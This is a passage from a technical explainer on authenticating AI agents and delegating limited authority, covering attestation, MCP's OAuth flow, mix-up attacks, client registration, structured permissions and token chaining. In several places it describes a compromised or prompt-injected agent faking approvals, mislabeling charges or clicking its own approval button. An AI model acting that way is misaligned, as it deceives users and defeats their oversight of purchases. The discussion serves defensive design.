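SPIFFE's check gives the signing service evidence about a program, but an outside service still has to trust the operator. Hardware attestation can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator alone. Recent Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips can run software in protected memory. The chip computes a digest of the software as it loads, then uses a key certified by the manufacturer to sign the digest and a random number from the checker. The checker compares the digest with the one it expects.

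When an agent runs an open-weight model on such a machine, the evidence can cover the model's weights if the measured software checks their digest before loading them. Most agents call a model that another company runs, so attestation of the agent's machine shows which program sends the requests but not which model answers them. To show which model answers, the provider would have to attest its own servers and publish a digest for each version of the model.

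Apple does something similar for the servers that process AI requests from iPhones. It lists the servers' approved software in a public log, and the phone encrypts its request so that only servers running listed software can read it. But Apple controls the phone, the software and the servers, whereas an errand for Ana may involve four companies.

A matching digest shows that the expected software started, but not that it is safe, and it usually doesn't cover the web pages, memories and instructions that reach the model later. Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read a server's memory traffic. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and could forge evidence that software was protected. This is a problem for an airline that wants to check on an agent's operator, because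 the operator may have physical access to the machine that produces the evidence.

Attestation, like the other proofs made during a TLS handshake, is hard to pass through proxies. At the July meeting, Tirumaleswar Reddy and Nathanael Ritz proposed carrying the evidence in the headers of each request. One participant objected that evidence has to be tied to the session, and pointed to a known vulnerability. Reddy replied that a unique random number ties it to the request. Another participant thought that attesting the platform and the agent's key together was very complex.

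## How does a user give an agent limited authority?

Even after Ana's assistant proves which program it is, the airline has to find out what Ana has allowed it to do. With OAuth, Ana logs in at the airline herself and approves a limited permission. The airline's authorization server then writes that permission into an access token.

### The authorization code flow

OAuth's usual procedure for this is the authorization code flow. MCP uses it for services that agents reach over the web, so suppose the airline takes bookings through an MCP server at mcp.airline.com. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, from the revision of July 28, 2026, the assistant gets its token like this:

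1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a metadata document and the scope that the request needs, such as `flights:book`.
2. The assistant downloads that document, which lists the authorization servers that issue tokens for mcp.airline.com. Here there is only one, auth.airline.com.
3. The assistant downloads the metadata of auth.airline.com, which gives the addresses of its login page and its token endpoint, where applications collect tokens.
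4. The assistant generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes a digest of it, the challenge.
5. The assistant opens Ana's browser at the login page. The link contains the assistant's identifier, the scope, the service it wants to use, the challenge, and a callback address for the browser to return to.
6. Ana logs in, reads which application is asking for what, and approves.
7. The authorization server sends her browser to the callback address with a short-lived code.
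8. The assistant sends the code and the verifier straight to the token endpoint. The server computes the digest of the verifier, compares it with the challenge from step 5, and returns an access token.
9. The assistant attaches the token to every request it makes to mcp.airline.com.

The server sends a code through the browser instead of the token because other programs may be able to read what passes through there. The verifier makes a copied code useless. The challenge is

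challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)),

where BASE64URL only rewrites the digest in characters that are safe in a web address. A thief who sees the code and the challenge can't work back to the verifier, so the token endpoint turns the thief away. This check is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to stop if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for it.

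PKCE shows only that whoever started the flow is also finishing it. An attacker can start a flow with their own verifier and send Ana the link, and if she approves, the digests will match. So the authorization server also has to compare the callback address with the ones registered for that application and refuse any other.

The first three steps need verified channels as much as the later ones do, because someone who could alter the document in step 2 could send Ana to a login page they control. The client must also check that the issuer named in the authorization server's metadata matches the name the client used to look it up. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a document from attacker.example that names honest.example as its issuer, which the client must reject.

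### Which authorization server replied?

An ordinary website that uses OAuth deals with a few authorization servers, which its developers chose. An MCP client may deal with dozens, and it finds them while running. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that an attacker then only needs to get the client to attribute a reply to the wrong server, without breaking any cryptography.

Suppose Ana also connects her assistant to a hotel service whose operator is dishonest. The operator can use a mix-up attack to get into her airline account. When the assistant opens the hotel's login page, the page redirects Ana's browser to the airline's login page and copies the assistant's identifier and challenge into the new link. Ana sees a genuine airline page and approves. The airline sends the code to the assistant. The assistant has the hotel on record for this login, so it sends the code and the verifier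 to the hotel. The hotel's operator then exchanges them at the airline for a token to Ana's account. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the assistant itself sends the hotel the verifier.

RFC 9207, an internet standard from 2022, prevents it by having the authorization server include its name with the code in step 7. The assistant saved the name it expected before opening the browser. If the two names are not identical, the assistant discards the code without sending it anywhere.

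MCP clients must compare the name whenever they receive one, even if the server's metadata did not state that one would be sent. Otherwise, the hotel could disable the check by leaving that statement out of its own metadata. The check also depends on the airline sending its name, which MCP currently recommends but does not require of authorization servers. If the hotel's metadata does not state that a name will be sent and the airline sends none, the assistant proceeds and the attack succeeds. According to the MCP specification, a later revision is expected to make sending the name compulsory.

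The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, describes the July changes as refinements that add no fundamentally new authorization concepts, but many servers don't yet use the existing ones. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) identified 7,973 live servers. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the sampled servers without authentication were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

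### What the token contains

MCP leaves the format of the token to the authorization server. In the common format, the token for Ana's flight might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | https://auth.airline.com | The authorization server that issued it |
| sub | ana-4821 | The user |
| act | https://assistant.example/client.json | The agent acting for her |
| aud | https://mcp.airline.com | The only service that should accept it |
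| scope | flights:book | What the agent may do |
| exp | One hour after issue | When it stops working |

Without the "act" field, this token would name only Ana, so an agent using it would be impersonating her. Some authorization servers name the agent in a different field, but South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation says the token must identify both the user and the agent, so that a log can show who gave the authority and who used it.

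In this example, every copy of the assistant's software shares the same agent identifier, so the airline can't tell from it which running copy made the purchase. The token can also identify only one user. An agent in a shared chat channel may take instructions from ten colleagues with different permissions, and no widely used protocol supported that when South's paper came out in October 2025.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server must reject a token issued for another service, and it must not forward the token it receives. The token is still a bearer token unless the parties add something like DPoP, so it should expire soon. To watch fares for weeks, the assistant also needs a refresh token, which the authorization server can grant or withhold under MCP.

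Permissions also tend to grow. When the assistant tries something that its token doesn't cover, the server names the missing scope in its reply. The assistant then sends Ana back to the approval page and requests the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any and she isn't prompted repeatedly. But an assistant that needed permission to cancel one booking in March may still be requesting that permission in December.

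### How the airline knows the assistant's name

Ana's decision in step 6 depends on the application's name on the approval page, so the airline needs a reliable source for that name and for the callback address. Developers used to register each application by hand at each service. This doesn't scale to MCP, where users connect applications and services whose developers have never heard of each other.

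The Model Context Protocol (MCP) at first relied heavily on dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself by sending its name and callback address to the authorization server. Anyone can register under any name, so a malicious program could register as Claude Desktop, an example given in a post on the MCP blog. The post also lists practical problems. Every installation gets its own identifier, so an administrator may find hundreds of entries for one application. The server has no safe way to tell an application that its registration has lapsed. Because anyone can add entries to the server's database, an attacker could fill it.

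The July revision deprecates dynamic registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. With these, the application's identifier is a web address at which its developer publishes a short file. Following the format in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the file for Ana's assistant could be:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
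  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server downloads the file, checks that the identifier inside exactly matches the file's address, and accepts only the callback addresses listed in it. An impostor can copy the file but can't publish it at assistant.example or receive a code sent there. The airline can then accept every assistant, or only those from domains it trusts, without first arranging anything with their developers (Carleton and Parecki, 2025, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*).

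So the airline and the assistant recognise each other in much the same way, by control of a domain name. The airline's check has the same weakness, since the owner of a lookalike domain can publish a valid file.

Programs on Ana's own computer are harder to recognise. Their callback address is usually localhost, meaning the same computer, where any program can listen for the reply. A malicious program could start the flow with the real assistant's identifier and collect the code. The airline would still fetch the real assistant's file, and Ana would see the real assistant's name. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that their design doesn't solve this. They suggest that the developer's servers sign a short-lived statement for each genuine copy, but note that an attacker could relay requests to the signing service. For now, under MCP, authorization servers should show extra warnings for these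 programs.

Developers also complained that few authorization servers supported dynamic registration. Speakeasy, which sells tools for building MCP servers, wrote that "only a handful" of OAuth providers had added the features MCP required. Zuplo, which sells software for managing access to web services, notes that Microsoft's Entra ID has no registration endpoint. But Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of the 2,428 MCP servers with OAuth (46%) advertised dynamic registration. The vendors were describing general-purpose login products, while Zhou and colleagues counted working MCP servers, whose operators had a reason to add it. At least 50 of those advertising it returned an error when the researchers tried to register. Support was patchy, but that alone would be a weak reason to replace dynamic registration.

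The security results are a better reason. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 of these servers and found registration flaws in 96.6% of them. One flaw they counted was accepting any callback address from an anonymous applicant. Open registration invites this, so the figure probably reflects the design more than careless programming. They also found approval pages that did not show the callback address, which is the user's only clue that the code is about to go to a stranger.

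### One flight, at most $400, this week

Suppose on Monday Ana tells her assistant, "Book me one flight to Lisbon, at most $400, this week." A scope is a string whose meaning the service defines. The scope `flights:book` lets the assistant book flights but sets none of these limits. The airline could invent a scope such as `flights:book:LIS:1:400USD`, but it would need a separate airline-specific string for every combination of destination, number and price, and the assistant would have to know which string to use.

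*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an internet standard from 2023 (RFC 9396), replaces the string with structured data. Ana's request could look like this, although the standard itself defines only the first three fields and leaves the others to the airline:

```
{
  "type": "flight_booking",
  "locations": ["https://mcp.airline.com"],
  "actions": ["purchase"],
  "destination": "LIS",
  "max_bookings": 1,
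  "max_price": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "400.00"},
  "departure": {"from": "2026-12-07", "to": "2026-12-13"}
}
```

The authorization server can show these limits on the approval page and attach them to the token, and it must refuse a request of a type it doesn't know. The two methods compare as follows:

| Part of the instruction | Plain scope | Rich authorization request |
|---|---|---|
| Book flights and do nothing else | Yes | Yes |
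| At most $400 | Only with a scope for that amount | Yes |
| One flight | Only with a single-use scope | Yes, if the airline counts bookings |
| Buy it this week | Yes, if the permission expires on Sunday | Yes |
| Fly this week | Only with a scope for those dates | Yes |

A limit of one flight is the hardest to enforce because the airline has to keep count, even when two requests arrive at the same moment. South's white paper suggests limiting credentials to a fixed number of operations, partly because that caps the damage if notice that permission has been withdrawn arrives late.

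Even then, each airline can enforce the limit only on its own sales. If Ana approves the same request at three airlines so that the assistant can pick the best fare, each will correctly allow one ticket, and she could end up with three. Only a party that sees all the purchases, such as her bank, can enforce a one-ticket limit across airlines. This is one aim of the payment mandates described in a later section.

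The core MCP specification uses scopes and doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on. Airlines also have no common "flight_booking" type, so an assistant would have to support each airline's own version.

### Turning a sentence into rules

Somebody also has to turn Ana's sentence into those fields, and the sentence is ambiguous. It is unclear whether $400 includes a suitcase, whether "this week" refers to the purchase or the journey, and whether a route with a change in Madrid counts as one flight.

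*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model draft the rules and the user confirm them. In its example, a user lets an agent work on the folders of "projectAlpha" but not on financial ones. A model lists the project's folders, writes a rule that allows them and denies "financials2023", and shows it to the user for correction. Ordinary software then enforces the rule, so an agent that misreads its instructions or is manipulated by hostile text still can't open the denied folder.

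They distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a report") from limits on resources ("read this folder") and argue for enforcing the resource limits. Software can check a list of permitted resources, but nobody can write down every step that drafting a report might involve. Natural-language instructions then guide the agent within those limits. Ana's budget fits this scheme well because software can check a price, but the instruction to "avoid unpleasant layovers" is harder to enforce this way.

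South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may mistranslate and that the user may miss the mistake, especially in a long policy. They also acknowledge that hostile text could influence the translation and produce a broader rule than the user wanted, and that rules go out of date. In the folder example, a rule that denies access to "financials2023" would not cover next year's accounts unless it also denied access to everything it didn't mention.

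They put the approved rules into a delegation credential made of three tokens:

- A user token identifies Ana. It is the same token that she gets today when she logs in to one site with an account from another, and it comes from her identity provider, such as Google.
- An agent token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token contains digests of the other two, the permitted scope, an expiry time and a way to withdraw it. Ana signs this one.

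This credential comes from Ana's side, and any service that trusts her identity provider can check it. In the ordinary OAuth flow, by contrast, the airline's authorization server issues a token for the airline alone. Ana's credential would suit an assistant that needs a flight, a hotel and a taxi, although each business would still have to enforce the limits. The identity provider could also learn which services her assistant uses, and South and colleagues acknowledge this loss of privacy.

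The other difficulty is that Ana needs a signing key, which most people don't have. An appendix describes having the identity provider issue the delegation token instead. This is easier to deploy, but the airline would then rely on the provider's assurance that Ana agreed, much as it relies on an authorization server's in OAuth.

### Where the approval has to happen

Many agents ask their users for approval before an important step. Suppose the assistant displays "Buy this ticket for $385?" and Ana clicks "Yes". This helps Ana, because the program around the model can hold back the purchase until she answers. But her click gives the airline no evidence that she approved the purchase, because the assistant's own software drew the button, chose the words next to it and reported the result. A faulty or compromised assistant could report a click that never happened, or show $385 and order a ticket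 for $900.

In the OAuth flow, auth.airline.com checks Ana's login and controls what the approval page shows her. This works as long as the assistant can't operate the page. An assistant that controls her browser, where she may already be logged in, can open the page and press the approval button itself. To prevent this, the authorization server would need to require something the assistant can't supply, such as Ana's fingerprint or a confirmation on her phone.

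Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for confirming a request on a second device. The assistant tells the authorization server whose approval it needs and for what. The server sends a notification to Ana's phone, and the assistant carries on with other work. Once she approves, the assistant gets the token by checking with the server at intervals, or the server notifies it that the token is ready or sends the token directly. South's white paper recommends this for agents whose tasks continue after the user has stopped paying attention. Ana can approve the purchase if the fare drops below $400 while she is at dinner, but if it drops while she is asleep, it may be gone by the time she wakes up unless she has approved the limits in advance.

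The request can include a message from the agent, which South's paper describes as useful because it gives the user context. But an agent acting on hostile text could misdescribe its own request, for example by labeling a $900 charge "Lisbon flight, $385". The phone should therefore display the price from the structured request, which the airline will enforce, and label the message as written by the agent.

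In a related MCP feature, a server sends the user to a web page for a sensitive step, such as entering a card number, so the details never pass through the agent.

### How many prompts will people read?

If Ana had to approve every step, she would soon stop reading the requests. South's paper gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would do so without reading it.

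The best-known measurements come from older prompts. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. The permissions were broad and technical, rather like many OAuth scopes.

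A year later, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt used data from Chrome and Firefox to study more than 25 million security warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, a third of Firefox's, and a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so warning design may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results show that people don't click through every warning.

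Neither study followed people through hundreds of prompts from an agent, but together they suggest asking users for permission rarely and in concrete terms. One question such as "Allow one flight to Lisbon for up to $400, departing by Sunday?" is easier to judge than a request for `flights:book`, and much easier than thirty separate requests. South's paper suggests that the user or an administrator set such limits once, and that the authorization server ask again only when a request looks unusual. Some of the risk then depends on how well the software identifies unusual requests.

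### Extend OAuth or replace it?

Specification writers disagree about how much of this needs a new protocol. Kasselman and colleagues, like the designers of MCP, want to combine existing OAuth standards. Their best argument is that services and libraries already support OAuth, and that developers would have to secure several incompatible systems if each group invented its own. But OAuth can be used only once somebody knows which permission to request. Kasselman and colleagues call the user's task a "mission" and say that translating it into permissions is out of scope. For Ana's flight, they therefore don't explain how her sentence becomes a structured request.

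The other two proposals are both called AAuth but differ in most other ways. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) proposes an extension of OAuth for customers who reach a company's agent by phone or text message, where no browser is available for a login page. Companies have typically given such systems a service account with access to every customer's data and relied on the software to pick the right customer. A language model in that role could invent an account number or be manipulated by a caller, and so access another customer's account.

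Under the extension, the agent asks the caller for personal details, such as full name, date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number. It passes them to the authorization server, which issues a token limited to that one customer if every detail matches. If the model garbles a detail, the combination will almost certainly match nobody. If 100 customers share a name, for example, a random error would match one of the others about once in three million cases, because four digits and eighty years of birth dates allow about 290 million combinations.

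However, a model's errors aren't always random. Rosenberg and White note that it might fill in a celebrity's birth date from its training data. The calculation also doesn't protect against a caller who has bought Ana's details from a data thief, a problem that call centres with human staff already have. A person must approve riskier actions through the authorization server, which shows the agent's stated reason word for word alongside the service's own description of each permission. The draft expired in April 2026 with the core of the new procedure still marked "Details to be filled in".

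*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a protocol in which every running agent has its own name and key and signs every request, so there are no bearer tokens to steal. Hardt, who helped write OAuth 2.0, objects mainly that it gives clients no identity of their own, so a client's identifier at Google isn't recognized at GitHub. That was tolerable when developers chose their services in advance, but agents discover services while they work and need new permissions mid-task.

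Ana would choose a "person server" to represent her. When the assistant first contacts the airline, the airline gives it a token addressed to that server. The assistant takes the token to the server, which asks Ana for approval. She can question the assistant before she decides. If she agrees, the server issues a second token that shows the airline who she is and what she has approved. Ana can then give all her approvals in one place, instead of on a different page for each airline and hotel.

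Client ID Metadata Documents have weakened Hardt's first argument, because they let an application use a web address as its identifier at every authorization server that supports them. But they identify an application, not each running copy of it. His argument about permissions in the middle of a task is stronger, since OAuth still requires another login and approval for every newly discovered service. With AAuth, however, a person server would build up a detailed record of Ana's life, and the airline would have to adopt the protocol and match the server's name for her to her existing frequent-flyer account. Hardt designed AAuth so that each party can adopt it separately, but Ana gains little until the services she uses have done so.

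The proposals also differ in who judges a request. A $400 limit needs no interpretation, so software can check it. Hardt's protocol also allows a mission in plain language, such as "get me to Lisbon without ruining my week", which can express wishes that no list of fields can. The person server can pass each request to a human or an AI to decide whether it fits the mission. If an AI decides, it relies partly on the assistant's explanation of why it needs the permission, and an assistant that has been misled by a web page will give a misleading explanation.

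## What happens to that authority when one agent calls another?

Ana's airline offers lower fares to members, and a program can look them up only through her frequent-flyer account. Her AI assistant calls another company's search agent. The search agent calls a fare tool that a third company runs, and the tool calls the airline's server. Ana has approved only the assistant, whose token lets it look up fares and book one flight for at most $400.

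The simplest arrangement is for each program to pass on the token it received. The airline will accept it because it is a bearer token. But the tool, which only has to look up fares, can now also buy a ticket, and the airline will log the assistant as the buyer. If the tool misbehaves, the airline can't block it without blocking the assistant too. The tool couldn't use a token tied to the assistant's key unless the assistant had also given it the key.

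*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "transitive delegation problem" for cases where one agent calls another and the final request passes every authentication check but is no longer tied to what the user authorized. An agent given the subtask "summarize", for example, should not inherit the calling agent's right to edit.

There are two main ways to prevent this. A central server can issue a new, narrower token for each call, or each program can narrow its own token before passing it on.

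### Token exchange

OAuth's method is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define as a request to an authorization server to swap one token for another. Suppose for now that the assistant, the search agent and the tool have all registered with the airline's authorization server:

1. The assistant sends the server its token and asks for one that is meant for the search agent and covers only `fares:read`.
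2. The server authenticates the assistant, applies its own policy and issues the new token.
3. The search agent exchanges the token it receives for one meant for the tool.
4. The tool exchanges that one for a token meant for the airline's server.

The last token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.airline.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.airline.com",
  "scope": "fares:read",
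  "exp": 1796644860,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://tool.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://searcher.example",
      "act": {
        "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" names the program making the call, and each layer inside it names the previous program in the chain. Ana remains the subject throughout. The tool can't buy anything with this token, and the airline can see how the request reached it.

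Jones and colleagues leave much of this to the server. It may issue a narrower token each time, but the standard doesn't require it to. It may also skip authenticating the program that requests a token, in which case anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

The standard does restrict how services use the chain. When a service decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the airline has banned the search agent for copying its prices. The token shows that the search agent took part, but a service that follows the standard can't reject the tool's request for that reason. The authorization server could enforce the ban by refusing the search agent's exchange, but not if that exchange took place at another company's server. A service also can't use the earlier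 actors to limit the number of agents in a chain.

The authorization server signs the finished token, but the standard doesn't require the assistant or the search agent to sign their own steps. It also doesn't require the server to check that the user's token and the actor's token come from the same task. An attacker who obtained one of each could combine them to get a token recording a delegation that never happened. A token can specify in advance who may exchange it, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

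### Transaction tokens

Inside the airline, a single purchase may pass through separate services for pricing, loyalty points, seats and payment. If they all passed along Ana's access token, a break-in at any of them would expose it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the server receiving requests from outside the company exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only inside the company. Each service passes this token on unchanged. It contains a transaction number, the user, the purpose and the details that must stay the same. For Ana's ticket, those details could be "BUY", "LIS" and "385.00".

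The signed details also protect the price, which a DPoP proof does not cover. If an intruder in the airline's network changes the price in a request, the new price will not match the token, and the payment service can refuse the request.

Transaction tokens last for minutes at most (six in the draft's example), but someone who copies one can use it during that time. A service can reject repeated transaction numbers, but only if all running copies of the service share a record of them, as with DPoP proofs. The company's token service may replace a transaction token with a narrower one, but never with a broader one or one for a different user. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes making such a replacement each time one agent hands over to another. The new token updates the information about the agents but keeps the original user and actor.

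The OAuth working group has reached consensus on the main draft, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues. The group plans to send it to the IETF's steering group for approval in December 2026, according to the draft's status page.

### Crossing from one company to another

In reality the search agent and the airline probably use different authorization servers. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, connect the two servers like this:

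1. The search agent finds out which authorization server the airline uses.
2. It exchanges its token at its own company's server for a signed grant addressed to the airline's server.
3. It presents the grant to the airline's server, which checks the signature and returns an access token.
4. It uses the access token at the airline.

The airline's server must already trust the search company's key and its right to issue such grants. It then depends on that company to report truthfully which customer it is acting for. An intruder who stole the signing key could write a grant for any customer the airline recognises, within whatever limits the airline sets for that company. The draft advises against refresh tokens here, partly because they would let the search agent keep its access after the user logs out of the first company's system.

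Either server may rewrite the information on the way. Ana may have different account names at the two companies, and the search company may remove details that the airline doesn't need. The draft doesn't define a format for what remains, so two companies can both follow it and still list the earlier agents differently. According to its status page, the IETF has approved the draft, which is waiting to be published as a standard.

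### Narrowing a token without a server

Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, and pass on the result without getting a new token from a server (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, *Macaroons*, 2014). Suppose the assistant lets the search agent buy a bargain immediately for up to $250, but keeps the decision on anything more expensive. The search agent then restricts the tool to searching.

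The airline starts with a secret key K and a random identifier n. HMAC is the keyed digest that TLS also uses to check its handshake. At each step, the previous result is the key for the next:

s0 = HMAC(K, n)

s1 = HMAC(s0, "price ≤ $400")

s2 = HMAC(s1, "price ≤ $250")

s3 = HMAC(s2, "action = search")

| Holder | Caveats in its macaroon | Code it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | price ≤ $400 | s1 |
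| Search agent | price ≤ $400, price ≤ $250 | s2 |
| Tool | price ≤ $400, price ≤ $250, action = search | s3 |

The airline recomputes s0 to s3 from K and the caveats it receives. If its result matches the tool's code, the airline checks the request against every caveat.

To buy a ticket, the tool would have to delete "action = search". That requires s2, but the tool has only s3, and nobody can feasibly compute an HMAC's key from its output. If the tool changes $250 to $900, the airline computes a different code and rejects the macaroon. The tool can add "price ≤ $900", but the older caveats still apply. The search agent could give the tool s2, but then the tool would have only the search agent's own $250 authority.

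A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. For example, the assistant could add a caveat requiring confirmation from a service that Ana uses to approve purchases. The airline would then refuse any request without that confirmation.

The main drawback is that only the airline can verify a macaroon, because verification requires the secret key K. The search agent can't tell whether a macaroon is genuine until it tries to use it. If the airline shared K with a partner so that the partner could verify macaroons too, the partner could also forge them. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem, and say that the only real advantages of macaroons over older certificate-based systems are efficiency and ease of adoption.

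### Narrowing tokens made for agents

Alongside macaroons, *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit tokens, which replace the shared secret with a chain of signed blocks. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the tokens. Blocks state limits in a small logic language, so they can express conditions as well as fixed values.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds on Biscuit for agents. In each block, an agent names itself and the next agent, narrows the permission and gives a reason. In one example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend up to $5.00. It lets a research agent search and browse with a $0.50 limit, and the research agent lets a temporary helper search with a $0.10 limit. The helper can finish by adding a block that records the result and its cost, here $0.03, but this is only the helper's own report unless another party also signs it.

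Each amount is a limit for a single token, and what an agent spends is not deducted from it. The orchestrating agent could give twenty research agents $0.50 each, a total of $10, and every token would pass verification. The surrounding software therefore has to track total spending.

Prakash measured the protocol's overhead on a laptop. A token with five delegations took up about 2.4 kilobytes, and checking it took 0.75 milliseconds in the slower of two implementations. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.4 milliseconds to an average run time of 2.7 seconds. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, 100 in each of six categories. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six categories. They have no rules against the other two, which were exceeding the permitted number of delegations and leaving the reason blank. The test therefore shows that the software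 enforces its own rules, but provides little evidence about whether it would stop an attacker who invents a plausible reason.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine narrowing with a central policy engine, which issues the original token. An agent can then delegate to another only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d,

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The marked letters belong to the new token. Because the action can't change, a booking token could never become a search-only one, and the tool would need a separate token for searching.

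In controlled scenarios with one or several agents, the system blocked every unauthorized action and allowed every legitimate one. It also stopped all attacks on GPT-5.4 in two public benchmarks, but those involve a single agent, so they test the policy engine more than the delegation. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for the benchmark tasks, and a deployment with looser policies would do worse.

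*InterSAGE* (2026) compares its design with two similar competitors, AIP and HDP. HDP is an internet draft for recording how authority passes from a person to successive agents. InterSAGE signs an agent's maximum permissions once and treats every later restriction as the overlap of two sets, so it does not need to run a logic language at each check.

### Revocation, privacy and audit

| | A server issues each token | Each holder narrows its own token |
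|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a server | Every step fails if the server is down | Agents can delegate without one |
| Revocation | The server can refuse the next exchange | The service needs a revocation list or a short expiry time |
| Privacy | The server sees every handover but can hide some from the service | No central observer, but later holders can read earlier limits |
| Audit | The server can log every handover | The service sees only the chains that reach it |

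A central server can enforce a revocation at each step, but it doesn't do so automatically. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event, so withdrawing the old token doesn't by default cancel the new one. Suppose each token lasts five minutes and Ana withdraws her permission just after the assistant's exchange. If the server checks only whether the token it receives has expired, the search agent can exchange its token at the last moment, and the tool can then do the same. The token the tool gets from that exchange expires almost 15 minutes after Ana withdrew her permission. The server can prevent this by checking Ana's permission at every exchange.

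With macaroons, an added caveat can't extend the expiry time, and every copy carries the identifier n. If the airline blocks n, all the copies stop working at once. Blocking only the tool's copy is harder, because the airline took no part in creating it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, very short lifetimes and a caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. Such a caveat makes the agents depend on a server again. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, while Suresh and Gao check every link for revocation each time an agent uses a token. South considers revoking such tokens offline an open problem.

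Privacy conflicts with auditing in both approaches. The search company may not want the airline to learn which tool it uses, but whoever investigates a wrong booking needs to know. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six variants that range from disclosing the whole chain to disclosing only the current actor. Logs can leak too, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services from logging a complete transaction token. Services may log a digest of the token, or its contents without the signature.

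An audit record is most reliable when the agent can't avoid creating it. In Suresh and Gao's system, the policy engine writes the log entry as part of each decision and puts the entry's number in the signed token. A macaroon, by contrast, lists its caveats but doesn't show who added them.

### Uber's agents

Uber has deployed the server-based approach at scale. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes the problem that led to it. An engineer on call asks an agent to look into an alert. That agent calls an investigation agent, which finds that the alert is badly configured and asks a monitoring agent to change the threshold. The proposed code change then appears under the monitoring agent's name, and nobody can trace it to the engineer.

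At Uber, each agent now requests a new token from a central service before every call. The agent presents the SPIFFE credential of the program it runs in, the token it received and the name of the next recipient. The service checks a registry to confirm that the agent is allowed to run in that program, which stops one program from posing as another's agent. It then issues a token that lasts for minutes, works only at that recipient and lists the person and agents involved so far, such as an engineer, an on-call agent and an investigation agent. A gateway in front of Uber's internal tools checks the token and can apply rules about both the engineer and the agent.

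Mathew and colleagues say that thousands of internal agents use the system. In a graph covering four days, 99% of exchanges took less than about 40 milliseconds. The 30 exchanges in a 30-exchange task would therefore rarely take more than 1.2 seconds in total, about as long as a single model call in Prakash's test. Mathew and colleagues give no figures on attacks prevented or on how much faster investigations have become.

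Uber also had to make sure that every agent took part, including those built before the system existed. It considered a proxy between agents, but the software inside an agent is what connects an incoming request to the calls that follow from it. The engineers therefore built the exchange into Uber's standard agent software, and are still moving older agents to it.

Uber uses a customised form of token exchange and intends to base access decisions on the full chain, which RFC 8693 rules out. Relying on the full chain is reasonable within one company, where a single trusted service writes every chain, but an airline has much less reason to trust a chain sent by a server it doesn't know.

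### What has no standard yet

No production-ready standard lets every service in a chain of three or more agents verify which person authorized the request, according to *AI Identity*, the April 2026 survey. The survey says this is because no widely deployed token format contains a chain that others can verify cryptographically, and because companies have no common vocabulary for permissions. If the assistant's company calls a permission `travel.lookup` and the airline calls it `fares:read`, software can't tell whether the second is narrower than the first. Cross-company chaining has since been approved, which helps with exchanging tokens but not with either of these problems.

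*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to use the "act" field in access tokens, transaction tokens and the grants that pass between companies. RFC 8693 also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges a token twice should appear in the chain twice.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that recent proposals all aim to preserve the chain of delegation, narrow the permission at each step, tie it to a task and leave evidence for auditors. It describes this as an intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

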